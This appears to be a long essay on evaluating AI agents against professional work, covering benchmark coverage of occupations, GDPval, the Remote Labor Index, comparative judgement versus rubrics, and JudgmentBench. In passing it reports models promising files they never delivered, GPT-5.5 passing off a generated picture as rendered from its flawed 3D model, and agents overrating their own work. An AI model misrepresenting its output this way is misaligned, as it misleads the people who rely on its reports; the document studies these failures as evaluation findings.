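Few evaluators draw their tasks from a list of the work, and their benchmarks cover it unevenly. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya et al., 2026) compared 43 agent benchmarks with the US labour market. The researchers used O\*NET to build a list of occupations, grouped into 23 job families, and a list of 41 skills. They sampled 10,288 of the benchmarks' 72,342 tasks, drawing small batches from the larger benchmarks until further tasks added almost no new categories. GPT-5 then assigned each task to all the occupations and skills it involved. In a check of 90 tasks, two people and the model agreed on about 90% of the assignments. The researchers then compared the number of tasks in each category with official figures for employment and pay.

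Computing and mathematical jobs dominate the benchmarks but make up only 7.6% of US employment. Management work is 88% digital but accounts for 1.4% of the benchmark examples, and legal work is 70% digital but accounts for 0.3%. The benchmarks mostly test skills in getting information and working with computers, and rarely test dealing with other people. Wang and colleagues attribute this pattern mainly to designers' preference for tasks that are easy to state and check. They grant that better software can speed up work in many other fields, but programming tests still miss much of what is specific to those fields.

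The study shows where tasks are missing more reliably than it shows where coverage is good. A category counts as covered if even one task falls into it. By this generous measure, the 43 benchmarks together cover 56.5% of the occupational categories, and GDPval, the broadest, covers 47.8%. A covered category may also contain only simplified versions of the work, and 27% of the tasks required just one skill. Some category assignments are debatable. Building a music recommendation system, for example, could count as media work or as computing. The study includes little physical work because the researchers found few robotics benchmarks with suitable written instructions. Share of national employment is the right measure only for claims about the whole economy. The consultancy doesn't need nursing tasks, but it should note that the popular benchmarks provide little evidence about agents' work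 on lease memos.

### Workers' ratings of thousands of tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues at MIT (2026) tried to cover nearly the whole range of occupations. They began with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and had GPT-4 pick out the 11,768 in which a language model could save at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 turned these into short scenarios that included all the necessary information. The researchers then recruited people in the US with at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation. Each participant first said whether a scenario was realistic and representative, and the researchers replaced those that failed. The participant then scored answers from five of 41 models, without knowing that models had written them. A score of 7 or more out of 9 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits.

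By July 2026 the study had 60,845 ratings on 6,648 tasks. Workers considered 60% of the answers usable without edits. They rated 49.7% as at least as good as an average worker's and 27% as better. These averages cover models dating from 2023 to August 2025. On tasks that take a person an hour and a half, the leading models' success rate rose from about 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to about 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

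The choice of tasks seems to have affected one of Mertens and colleagues' main conclusions. They found that the success rate fell by only about 6.6 percentage points when tasks were ten times as long, whereas METR had found a far steeper decline. They tested several explanations, including errors in the reported times, and think the most likely is that METR used research and software tasks with fairly definite answers, while their own tasks were open-ended and came from all kinds of jobs.

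Because of the first filter, the results by occupation cover only work that consists at least partly of text. Installation, maintenance and repair had the highest success rate, 69.0%, but that figure doesn't measure whether AI can repair a boiler. Legal work had the lowest, 49.8%. Each answer received about one rating on average, which is enough for an average over thousands of tasks but not to tell whether a single low rating reflects a poor answer or a strict rater. The models had no files to open and nobody to consult, and the researchers told them to keep their answers under 700 words.

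### The case against self-contained tasks

This last restriction is the focus of Brand and Burnham's February 2026 analysis of GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a set of tasks from banking, consulting and corporate law. In all three, the agent receives one fixed set of instructions, works alone and hands in its result. An employee has to find out what the client wants, adjust after feedback, handle several tasks at once and follow company policies that nobody repeats in each request. None of the three benchmarks tests these skills, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that an agent could take over a whole job. Brand and Burnham expect high scores to mean that people will delegate more of the execution and spend more of their time planning and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents.

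Self-contained tasks are still useful tests, although they limit what a high score means. Brand and Burnham expect progress on them to accompany real usefulness, and note that a self-contained brief is fairly realistic for freelance work, where the freelancer knows little about the client. Self-contained tasks also give every agent the same information, which makes it easier to attribute differences in scores to the agents and allows other teams to repeat the test. If the consultancy plans to give agents complete briefs and have a partner check the drafts, a self-contained task is close to the actual job.

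Some benchmarks now include more of the disorder found in real work. The folders in APEX-Agents already contained duplicate files and unrelated projects. *ShellBench* (2026) describes AutomationBench, whose designers planted misleading records in simulated business software, and Workspace-Bench, where a folder may hold several old versions of the same file. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), some tasks change while the agent is working or require it to contact the user. *Agents' Last Exam* (2026) has long workflows designed with more than 250 industry experts, and agents fully completed fewer than 1% of the tasks on its hardest tier on average. Longer tasks only partly address the objection, though, because a long workflow can still come with perfect instructions.

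### How much context to give

The amount of context the evaluator gives the agent changes what a task measures. According to Hua and colleagues, if the evaluator supplies selected sources, the task is a weaker test of whether the agent can find the right ones. If the evaluator prescribes the form of the result, the task is a weaker test of whether the agent can work out what is needed.

The consultancy can measure the effect by giving both agents the same ten lease requests in three versions and counting the memos that respect the client's limits. In this invented trial, each agent gets three right by luck when given only the brief. When they also receive a folder of the client's earlier memos, call notes and board minutes, A gets six right and B gets nine. When the brief states the limits, both get nine. A can follow the limits but often fails to find them in the minutes. The results in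 the earlier table came from the version with the folder, so part of A's weakness on leases may disappear if account managers write the limits into every brief.

In one experiment, Patwardhan and colleagues cut GDPval's instructions to 42% of their original length on average, leaving out details such as where to find data in the files and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context.

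Such vagueness may be part of the work. The bakery's owner might write only "Should we open a second shop?", and a good consultant would ask about money, timing and leases before starting. If the evaluator expands the request into a page of instructions, the test leaves out a skill the client pays for. But a vague request is fair only if the agent can find the missing information, by searching a folder or asking a question. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* tests agents both alone and with a simulated user who can steer them. The consultancy could have an account manager play the client and answer from a prepared sheet, so that both agents get the same answer to the same question. The evaluator can then fairly count it as a mistake if an agent neither asks about the lease nor states what it assumed.

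## Comparing the agent's work with a professional's

If people already do the work, the most direct standard for judging an agent's results is a professional's work on the same task, called the reference work. A rater reads the brief, compares the agent's work with the reference work without knowing which is which, and decides whether one is better or they are equally good. The win-or-tie rate is the share of comparisons in which the rater judges the agent's work better or equally good. The invented consultancy can set this up cheaply because it still has the memos its junior consultants wrote for last year's requests.

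### What "as good as" means

The rate depends as much on the professional's work as on the agent's. Suppose the agent's 20 memos win or tie 14 times against the juniors' first drafts, but only six times against the versions that went to clients after a partner had corrected them. The firm should use the first drafts for comparison if partners would still correct the agent's memos, and the corrected versions if it wants to send the agent's memos out unread. In both cases it should choose the reference memos at random, because picking the best of last year's would hold the agent to a standard that the firm's own staff rarely reach.

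The professional may also have known things that the agent didn't, such as the bakery's limit on leases. The agent may then lose the comparison because it lacked information that a phone call would have provided.

A comparison also doesn't show whether either piece is good. The maintainers in METR's study, for instance, rejected about a third of the human-written changes that their projects had once accepted. When both memos are unusable, the rater still has to pick one or declare a tie, and a tie counts in the agent's favour. When both are excellent, the slightly duller one loses, even though the client would have been happy with it. The firm can avoid both problems by asking raters first whether they would accept each memo as it stands, and then which they prefer. This adds little work because raters have to read both memos anyway.

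### GDPval

GDPval, by Patwardhan and colleagues at OpenAI, uses professionals' work as the standard in 44 occupations. It has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, and OpenAI has published 220 of them, five per occupation. The task writers had at least four years' experience in their field, and 14 on average. They also had to pass a video interview, a background check and a quiz. The writers based each task on real work and supplied the request, often with files attached, and a finished deliverable. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average, and a few take weeks.

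A model screened each task, then at least three experts (five on average) reviewed it, and its writer revised it between reviews. Such review matters more in a comparison than in an ordinary test, because the professional who wrote the request knew what it meant. An unclear request can therefore make the agent's deliverable look wrong beside the professional's.

For the 220 published tasks, other experts from the same occupation read the request and the files, ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables, and explained their ranking in writing. Each comparison took over an hour on average. For the main results, each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt. That makes 1,980 comparisons per model, or roughly a year of full-time work for one person.

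Graders could sometimes guess where a deliverable came from without a label. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from the files but left the style unchanged. They report, for example, that OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok. A grader who dislikes AI writing, or is impressed by it, could have been influenced by these clues. Rewriting every deliverable in a neutral style would have hidden them, but the experts were also judging style.

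Two human graders agreed on 71% of comparisons, and an automated grader that OpenAI trained agreed with the humans on 66%. These raw figures include agreement by chance, and they show that the verdict on a single deliverable often depended on who gave it. Random differences between graders largely cancel out over 1,980 comparisons, but a preference that most graders share does not. For example, if the automated grader favors long documents more than experts do, extra comparisons will not correct its score.

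In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 came closest to the professionals. Experts judged 47.6% of its deliverables to be as good as the human's or better. It did especially well on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was strongest on accuracy, including following instructions and getting calculations right. A single win-or-tie rate doesn't show that difference, which would matter more to someone buying tax calculations than to someone buying brochures.

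According to the written explanations, Claude, Gemini and Grok lost most often because they had not fully followed the instructions, while GPT-5 lost most often because of formatting. Gemini and Grok frequently promised a file but did not supply it.

Some of these faults were easy to fix. Patwardhan and colleagues wrote a general prompt that told GPT-5 to check its work and view its pages as images before submitting them. GPT-5 then inspected its deliverables in 97% of runs, up from 15%. The prompt eliminated the black squares that had spoiled more than half of its PDFs, and reduced the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. It also raised GPT-5's win rate by five percentage points, so part of the original gap between the model and the professionals arose because the model hadn't been told to check its work.

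All of these models are now more than a year old, and anyone comparing a newer GDPval score with the 47.6% needs to know whether human experts or OpenAI's automated grader produced it. OpenAI offers the grader as a public service, so a developer can score a new model on the 220 tasks without hiring experts. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts; they do not consider the grader a full substitute, and they withheld its results for some tasks because of its limitations. Scores from human experts can be compared with the 2025 results if the tasks and procedure are the same. The automated grader's score mainly shows how a model compares with others it has graded.

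### The Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead judges work by whether a client would accept it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, created it with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and evaluations to AI developers. The benchmark contains 240 freelance projects, most of them from people who work through the online marketplace Upwork. Each includes the brief, the input files and the professional's finished work. One project was to turn a recorded voice-over into a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Another was to redesign an existing engagement ring around a stone of a different shape.

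The researchers recruited 358 freelancers and collected 550 projects, then removed those that were incomplete or unsuitable. They left out work that involves dealing with the client, physical labour, or results that take months to appear, such as a higher search ranking for a website. The remaining projects took the professionals 28.9 hours on average, although half took 11.5 hours or less. The median price was $200. Only ten of the projects are public, which makes it harder for developers to train models on the rest.

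Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for individual projects, but found that a deliverable could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. Evaluators therefore compare the agent's whole deliverable with the professional's within a fixed time, give it one of three grades, and explain the grade in writing.

1. The agent's work does not satisfy the brief as well as the professional's, or is of much lower quality, so a reasonable client would not accept it.
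2. It satisfies the brief as well as the professional's, and a reasonable client would accept it.
3. It meets the standard for a 2 and is also better overall than the professional's.

In Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, three people evaluate each deliverable and the majority decides. The automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. Scale Labs reports 94.4% agreement, but when nearly every deliverable fails, evaluators will often agree by chance.

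The "reasonable client" is imaginary. Evaluators don't ask the person who commissioned the ring, who might have accepted a weaker design for a tenth of the price or rejected a competent one on taste. An imagined client lets evaluators apply one standard to hundreds of projects, but their judgements are predictions about clients that nobody has tested on the clients themselves.

Grade 1 covers everything from a near miss to an empty file, so it helps to look separately at why projects failed. Some failed in more than one way. In the early results, 45.6% of failures involved poor quality and 35.7% involved incomplete work, such as a video that stopped halfway. Another 17.6% involved corrupt, empty or wrongly formatted files, and 14.8% involved inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one view to the next. A developer could fix many of the file problems fairly quickly, but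 fixing amateurish design probably requires a better model.

The researchers also measure success in money. Suppose an agent attempts three projects for which professionals charged $200, $500 and $1,000, and completes only the $200 project, at a cost of $50. Its automation rate is 33%, but it has earned only $200 of a possible $1,700. Using the cheaper acceptable option for each project would reduce the total bill from $1,700 to $1,550. The researchers call this 8.8% reduction autoflation. The calculation leaves out the cost of checking which of the three deliverables a client would accept.

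### From 2.5% to 15.8%

When the benchmark appeared in October 2025, the best agent completed 2.5% of the projects. By July 2026, the best rate had risen to 15.8%. Human evaluators graded all the results in the table. The project counts are calculated from the rates.

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Cowork | 4.2% | 10 |
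| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

The 15.8% figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, and Scale Labs reports the same number. The newsletter Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Chance is a larger source of uncertainty, because Opus 4.8 is only five projects ahead of GPT-5.5 and Scale Labs publishes no margin of error for these rates.

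The harness improved along with the models. At launch, agents could spend up to $30 per project. By July 2026 the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and a Linux desktop with over 30 professional programs for tasks such as 3D modelling and video editing. The Center for AI Safety also added a critic, a second agent that opened the files and compared them with the brief so that the first agent could revise its work. The critic improved results, partly because agents tend to overrate their own work. The rise from 2.5% to 15.8% therefore reflects better models, better harnesses and higher spending limits.

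Even the improved agents usually fell short. The Center for AI Safety published three of Fable 5's deliverables as examples and judged that a client would not accept any of them as finished work. The ring looked much better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone were crudely rounded. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, which was supposedly rendered from its 3D model of the room. The 3D model was misshapen, and a rater who looked only at the picture would have missed this.

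An automated judge has the same weakness if it can't operate the software. The Center for AI Safety built one and adjusted it so that its average pass rate for four older agents matched the human evaluators' 3.3%. It then passed far more of the newer models' projects than humans had, 17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5 and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it could help a developer track relative progress. But a reader who mistook its 17.9% for a human-graded score would conclude that GPT-5.5 had beaten Fable 5.

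### Why the two benchmarks gave such different levels

In 2025, the best agent on GDPval matched or beat professionals in almost half of the comparisons, while the best agent on the Remote Labor Index did so on one in 40 projects. Both figures could be right, because the tests differ in several ways.

Task length is the most obvious difference, at 28.9 hours on average against seven, but it probably explains less than it seems to. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the freelance projects by how long professionals had taken, the newer models' success rates did not fall as the projects got longer. Current models finished in minutes some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly.

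The kind of work seems to matter more. Many freelance projects require a 3D model, an animation or a sound recording, which the agent has to make with graphical software. GDPval includes design files, audio and video too, although Mazeika and colleagues describe its tasks as work that many professions share, such as writing, web searches and administration. Still, language models have been trained far more on producing reports than on 3D modelling.

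The raters also applied different standards. A GDPval expert only had to find the agent's deliverable as good as the human's overall, so good structure and clear writing could make up for a mistake. In the Remote Labor Index, the agent's work had to satisfy the brief as well as the professional's did and also be acceptable to a client, so one missing file could be enough for a 1. But asking whether a client would accept the work can be the more lenient test. If the professional's work is far better than the client needs, the agent's deliverables can lose most comparisons even though the client would accept them.

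The harnesses differed too. For GDPval, OpenAI gave its own models web search and a tool for running code, and used Claude through its ordinary app because the app could create files. The first freelance tests ran agents either on a command line or in an environment with a mouse and keyboard, and reported the better result. An agent without suitable 3D software would have failed the ring project even if it understood jewellery well.

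The published results aren't enough to calculate how much each difference contributed. An evaluator could measure the effect of the standard by asking some raters GDPval's question and others the Remote Labor Index's question about the same deliverables. Until someone does, "agents match professionals half the time" and "agents can do 2.5% of remote work" are both poor summaries of what AI could do in 2025, because each is true only of its own tasks, standard and harness.

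### Judging against a bar

For some work, there is no professional's version to compare with the agent's. When models designed new AI evaluations for METR's November 2026 update, METR's staff graded the designs against a minimum standard. The staff were suitable judges because they would also be using the designs.

The staff considered none of the designs useful, but *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar". A year earlier, every model had been "clearly below the bar". These results are compatible if the bar was lower than what METR would need to adopt a design. In that case, models have improved noticeably but have not yet produced anything METR would use, and reporting either result alone would mislead. Evaluators who use a bar should therefore state what someone could do with work that just clears it.

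In another of METR's tasks, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. This is probably the test using a dataset of rated conceptual arguments that METR (2026) lists among those it ran on Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release. The model's output is a judgement, so the standard has to come from people's judgements, and a different group might have set a different standard. Faisal reports that Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge having only a few judgement tasks, which makes it hard to predict how quickly models will improve at them.

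Grading against a bar keeps the result from depending on how good one professional's work happened to be, but the graders have to remember where the bar is. If the consultancy's partners read ten poor memos in a row, an average one may look acceptable. Mixing in a few memos that the firm has already graded, without saying which, would show whether the partners had become more lenient.

### When a 55% win-or-tie rate hides unusable memos

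The invented consultancy tests two more agents, C and D, on 100 randomly chosen requests from last year. A rater compares each agent's memo with the junior consultant's draft, without knowing who wrote which. An account manager and a checker then use the firm's four yes-or-no questions to decide whether each memo is usable. They also mark a fault as severe if a client who followed the advice could break a contract or lose a lot of money.

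| Out of 100 memos | Agent C | Agent D | Junior consultants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better than the junior's draft, or as good | 55 | 55 | |
| Usable | 85 | 96 | 94 |
| Unusable, without a severe fault | 11 | 4 | 5 |
| Unusable, with a severe fault | 4 | 0 | 1 |

C produced 15 unusable memos and D produced four, but the firm would still choose the cheaper agent if it looked only at the win-or-tie rate. Twelve of C's unusable memos lost their comparisons, and three won or tied. In two of those three comparisons, the junior's draft was also unusable. In the third, C recommended a ten-year lease to a client who refuses any lease over five years, but the rater didn't know the client and preferred C's clearer writing.

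The rate can also make C look worse than it is. C lost 45 comparisons, but 33 of the losing memos were usable and lost only because the juniors had done better. Overall, 85% of C's memos met the firm's definition of good work, so a partner would be badly wrong to take 55% to mean that C fails almost half the time.

Severe faults should be counted separately because they cost much more than other faults. If the firm sent out 600 memos a year without reading them, it could expect 24 with a severe fault if C wrote them and six if the juniors did. At €21,000 each, the firm's earlier guess for the cost of a bad lease memo, the extra 18 would cost €378,000. Replacing the juniors' nine hours per memo would save 5,400 hours, or €270,000 at €50 an hour. C would therefore lose the firm money, even though its memos are usually as good as the juniors' or better.

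Severe faults should do little harm if a partner reads every draft and notices them. But partners may miss some, since a rater has already preferred the memo with the ten-year lease. The firm could test this by slipping a few memos with known severe faults into the partners' usual reading and counting how many they catch.

The difference between four severe faults and one is also small and could be luck. D had no severe faults but may still be unsafe, since an agent with a true rate of 2% would produce none in 100 memos about 13% of the time. Before paying for a larger test, the firm should read C's four faulty memos closely. If all four concern leases, it can leave lease memos to its consultants and consider C for the rest.

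## Comparisons or scores: choosing the form of the judgement

Evaluators also have to decide what kind of judgement to ask raters for. An account manager at the invented consultancy who has read agent A's memo for the bakery could give it 7 out of 10 (an absolute rating), award it 13 of 20 points against a list of criteria (a rubric total), or read agent B's memo for the same request and say which is better (comparative judgement). GDPval asked its experts to rank deliverables, while METR's staff judged evaluation designs against a minimum standard. The same people can reach different conclusions about the same work depending on which kind of judgement they are asked for.

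### Why comparing may be easier than rating

Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) point out in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* that ratings are hard to combine because people attach different meanings to the numbers. Suppose a strict partner would give two memos 5 and 6, and a lenient partner would give them 8 and 9. If asked to compare the memos, both would choose the second. But if the lenient partner scores only the first memo and the strict partner only the second, the worse memo gets 8 and the better one gets 6.

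Even one rater's impressions of the same work vary from day to day. The psychologist Louis Thurstone built a theory of measurement on this fact in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927). In his account, a sample of handwriting looks better on some occasions than on others, with impressions spread around a most common value. An observer in a generous mood who looks at two samples together will think more highly of both than usual, so the mood largely cancels out of the comparison.

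A rater may be more likely to identify the better of two memos when reading them together. Suppose the rater's impression of each memo varies with a standard deviation of 1, and one memo is on average 1 unit better. If the rater marks them on different days and the impressions vary independently, the difference between the impressions has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1) = 1.41, and the better memo is rated higher 76% of the time. If the rater reads them together and the impressions have a correlation of 0.8, the standard deviation falls to √(1 + 1 − 2 × 0.8) = 0.63, and the better memo is rated higher 94% of the time.

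Later researchers have taken this as a reason to expect comparisons to be more reliable than ratings, but Thurstone was more cautious. He noted that an unusually fine sample can make its neighbour look worse, which works against the effect of the shared mood. For complicated things such as handwriting, he thought it safe to assume a correlation of zero. In that case the shared mood would not make comparisons more reliable, although raters would still not need to share a scale.

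*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested both forms with the same experts and paintings. Fifteen experts, five for each of three genres, rated 150 Chinese paintings from 1 to 5 and also compared pairs of paintings within a genre. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the experts' rankings was 0.795 for rankings based on comparisons and 0.697 for those based on ratings. The experts had made many more comparisons than ratings, but the advantage of comparisons remained when the researchers used equal numbers of each. It tended to be larger for more subjective qualities, such as artistic conception.

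Experts can agree and still be wrong. In *Three Psychophysical Laws*, Thurstone observes that where a quality has no objective measure, the proportions in his theory are only proportions of similar judgements, not of correct ones. Comparisons also do not produce agreement where tastes differ. Kinnear and colleagues reanalysed 101 sets of comparisons, mostly from education. Three sets, in which members of the public compared samples of coffee, ice cream or pizza, had unusually low reliability even though each item appeared in more than 100 comparisons.

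### Turning wins into scores

The usual way to turn a pile of choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each agent a score, here a for agent A and b for agent B, and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the scores:

P(A beats B) = e^(a − b) / (1 + e^(a − b))

If agents A and B have scores a and b, the odds that A beats B in the model are e^(a − b), where e is about 2.718 and odds means wins per loss. If the scores are equal, each agent wins half the time. Adding differences in score multiplies the corresponding odds.

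Suppose the consultancy compares agents A and B on 40 requests, and B and C on another 40. A beats B 30 times and loses 10, which gives odds of 3 and a difference in score of 1.10. B beats C 24 times and loses 16, which gives odds of 1.5 and a difference of 0.41. Nobody has compared A with C, but the model predicts odds of 3 × 1.5 = 4.5, so A should win 4.5 of every 5.5 comparisons, or about 82%.

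Such predictions let the evaluator skip some pairs, which saves a lot of work when there are many things to compare. Ten agents, for example, make 45 pairs. Kinnear and colleagues found that a reliable scale generally needs about ten comparisons for each item. Good agents may need more, since they may be harder to tell apart than school essays. Kinnear and colleagues also cite evidence that adaptive pairing, in which software uses the results so far to choose the next pair, makes the scores look more reliable than they are. Random pairing avoids this problem.

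Now suppose the firm does compare A with C, and A wins only 22 times out of 40, or 55%, well below the model's prediction. Some of the shortfall may be chance. With so few comparisons, the prediction could reasonably have been anything from 63% to 92%, and chance alone would produce a mismatch this large about one time in 40. If further comparisons confirm the 55%, a single score per agent can't describe the raters' choices.

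One explanation is that the agents differ in several ways at once. A may beat B because its advice is clearer, while C has such good sources that many raters forgive its vague advice. The requests may also differ between comparisons. For example, more of the requests used to compare A and C may have concerned leases, where A is weak. In extreme cases the preferences form a circle. Suppose one rater cares about advice and ranks the agents A, B, C, a second cares about sources and ranks them B, C, A, and a third cares about brevity and ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three then prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

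Fitting the model to all 120 comparisons would hide the problem. B and C each won 34 times, so they would get the same score, and the model would give A a 65% chance of beating either one. But A won 75% of its comparisons with B and 55% of those with C. Evaluators should publish the wins and losses for every pair alongside the scores, so that readers can see where the model fits badly.

### Fifty-one lawyers, two forms of judgement

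*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms on legal work. Its 30 tasks came from a private collection belonging to Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. Sixteen concern business deals and 14 concern litigation. One task is to write an email telling a client what it may not do between signing a deal and closing it. Legal experts wrote a rubric for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

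To test comparisons and scores fairly, the researchers needed to know which outputs were better without relying on either method, so they created the differences themselves. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" in six respects, including analytical depth, precision and completeness, and generated 50 versions at each level for every task. They kept the differences fairly subtle. When GPT-5.4 compared neighbouring levels as a check, it chose the higher one only about two-thirds of the time.

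The raters were 51 lawyers with three to 35 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or chose the better one in each of the three pairs. The lawyers alternated between the two forms from task to task and never used both on the same task. They produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

| | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
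|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which a lawyer's judgement favoured the higher level | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Average rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling the lawyers' judgements | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgement | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

Guessing would give 50% in the first row and an average correlation of 0 in the second. By both measures, the comparisons recovered the intended order better than the rubric scores, which did little better than guessing. The difference looks far bigger in the correlations than in the percentages.

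Pooling is part of the reason. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If each lawyer is right 66.9% of the time, independently of the others, a majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time, compared with only about 64% if each is right 54.2% of the time. Pooling therefore widens a gap of 13 percentage points between individual judgements to 29. This calculation is only a rough guide for the rubrics, because Yang and colleagues averaged the rubric scores instead of counting votes.

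Using only three levels exaggerates the contrast further. Without ties, the rank correlation can then take only four values: 1 for the intended order, 0.5 if two neighbouring levels are swapped, and −0.5 or −1 for anything worse. A slim majority for the right order on every pair therefore gives a correlation of 1, just as a unanimous vote would, while a slim majority for the wrong order on one pair lowers it by at least half a point.

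The correlation of 0.908 applies to pooling many lawyers' choices. A single choice matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, which is the more relevant figure for an evaluation that asks one lawyer once. Pooling more rubric scores may not help at all, because extra raters make the scores more precise but don't correct criteria that fail to match the difference in quality.

The time saved by comparing also depends on the number of outputs. Three outputs require either three scores or three comparisons, so comparing them took the lawyers less than half as long as scoring them. At the median speeds, scoring ten outputs would take about 47 minutes, but comparing all 45 pairs would take about 86. An evaluator could compare only some of the pairs, but the resulting scores would be less certain. Yang and colleagues add that the lawyers may have been quick partly because they used shortcuts,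 such as preferring the longer text.

### How much of the result was length

Always choosing the longer output would have identified the higher-level one in 99.3% of the pairs, and the excellent outputs were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones. The lawyers were right only 66.9% of the time, so they clearly didn't rely on length alone, but it could still have influenced them.

Yang and colleagues tested this by reversing the lengths. They kept each excellent output and had the same model write a new version of the weaker one, longer than the excellent output by about as much as the old version had been shorter. For example, if the excellent output had 1,000 words and the weaker one 500, the new version had about 1,500. Twelve of the lawyers then repeated 300 of their earlier comparisons using the new versions. They chose the excellent output 43.7% of the time, down from 70.3%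 with the original lengths.

To estimate how much of the preference was associated with length, the researchers assumed that being longer helps the excellent output exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. They also assumed that nothing else about the comparison changed. If L is the contribution of length in percentage points and Q is the contribution of everything else, then:

50 + Q + L = 70.3

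50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives 13.3 for L and 7.0 for Q. The lawyers' original preference was 20.3 points above chance, and length accounts for 13.3 of those points, or about 66%. The estimate is rough because there were only 12 lawyers, and the true share could plausibly be from 44% to 94%.

Even a large share would not prove that the lawyers were biased. A longer legal analysis may cover an exception that a shorter one omits, and the rewritten outputs may have contained more useful material as well as more words. The size of the gap in length also seems to have mattered little in the original comparisons. When pairs were divided into quarters by that gap, lawyers chose the higher level in 64.0% of pairs in the quarter with the smallest gaps and 65.7% in the quarter with the largest.

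The reversal test did not include rubric scoring, so it cannot show how much of the comparisons' lead over rubrics would remain if lengths were equal. I expect the lead would shrink, but I can only guess by how much.

Another result raises doubts about the intended order itself. Lawyers with four to seven years' experience chose the higher level 74.3% of the time, but those with 20 years or more did so only 55.7% of the time. The most experienced group had just seven lawyers, so the difference may be due to chance. It may also mean that senior lawyers' idea of excellent work differs slightly from the one in the prompt.

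### One set of rubrics

The study compared comparative judgement with the rubrics Harvey supplied, and other rubrics might have done better. Yang and colleagues found that outputs from different levels received the same points on individual criteria about three-quarters of the time. If a criterion is whether a memo mentions a deadline, for instance, two memos that both mention it get the same points, even if one explains the consequences far better. How people write and test criteria therefore matters a great deal. In *RubricBench* (2026), human annotators' accuracy at choosing the better answer fell to 61.0% when they had to follow rubrics written by a model instead of by people.

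The way the researchers created the three levels may also have favoured comparisons. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of methods for grading legal answers, objects that all six respects improved or worsened together. Real answers differ in which issues they cover, and rubrics are designed to record those differences. Yang and colleagues also tested outputs that were strong in some respects and weak in others, and comparisons still recovered the intended order more often, by 58% to 45%, but GPT-5.4 made those judgements rather than lawyers.

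Rubrics have worked well in other settings. Nagl describes a study of four US law-school exams in which GPT-5 used the professor's own rubric and gave grades that closely followed the professor's. Comparing pairs of answers with the same rubric did not improve the results.

Sensitivity to small differences also has a drawback, because some of those differences are irrelevant. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested language models as judges by making each judge's less preferred answer more assertive, wordier or more flattering. The judges then changed their preference in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers directly, but in only 9% when they scored each answer alone. When two answers followed their instructions equally well, the judges declared a tie in at most 7.3% of direct comparisons, but gave equal scores at least 84.6% of the time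 when scoring separately.

The four judges in that experiment were old open models. In Yang and colleagues' study, eight newer models all recovered the intended order more often by comparing outputs than by scoring them. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, recovered it in 89.0% of comparisons but only 46.5% of the time with the rubric. However, the better output was nearly always the longer one, so a preference for longer outputs would have improved the models' results.

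### What a ranking leaves out

A developer who learns only that raters preferred B's memo to A's doesn't know whether to change, for example, the sources, the advice or the formatting in A's. Reasons can also be a legal requirement. Nagl notes that German law entitles exam candidates to the essential reasons for their grade, which a preference alone doesn't provide.

Bradley-Terry scores also have no natural zero. Adding 5 to every agent's score would leave all the predictions the same, so a high score doesn't mean that an agent is good. The gap between two agents' scores reflects how consistently raters prefer one to the other, which may have little to do with how much the difference between the agents matters. If A's memos were identical to B's except for a slightly neater table, A might win 90% of the comparisons even though the neater table wouldn't help any client make a better decision.

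The winner may also be unusable, as it can be in a comparison with reference work. *BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 100 tasks that junior investment bankers do, such as building a financial model or a client presentation. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Grok 4 on 98% of the tasks, and GPT-5.4 scored higher than GPT-5.2 on 70%. Yet bankers rated none of the agents' work as ready to send to a senior colleague.

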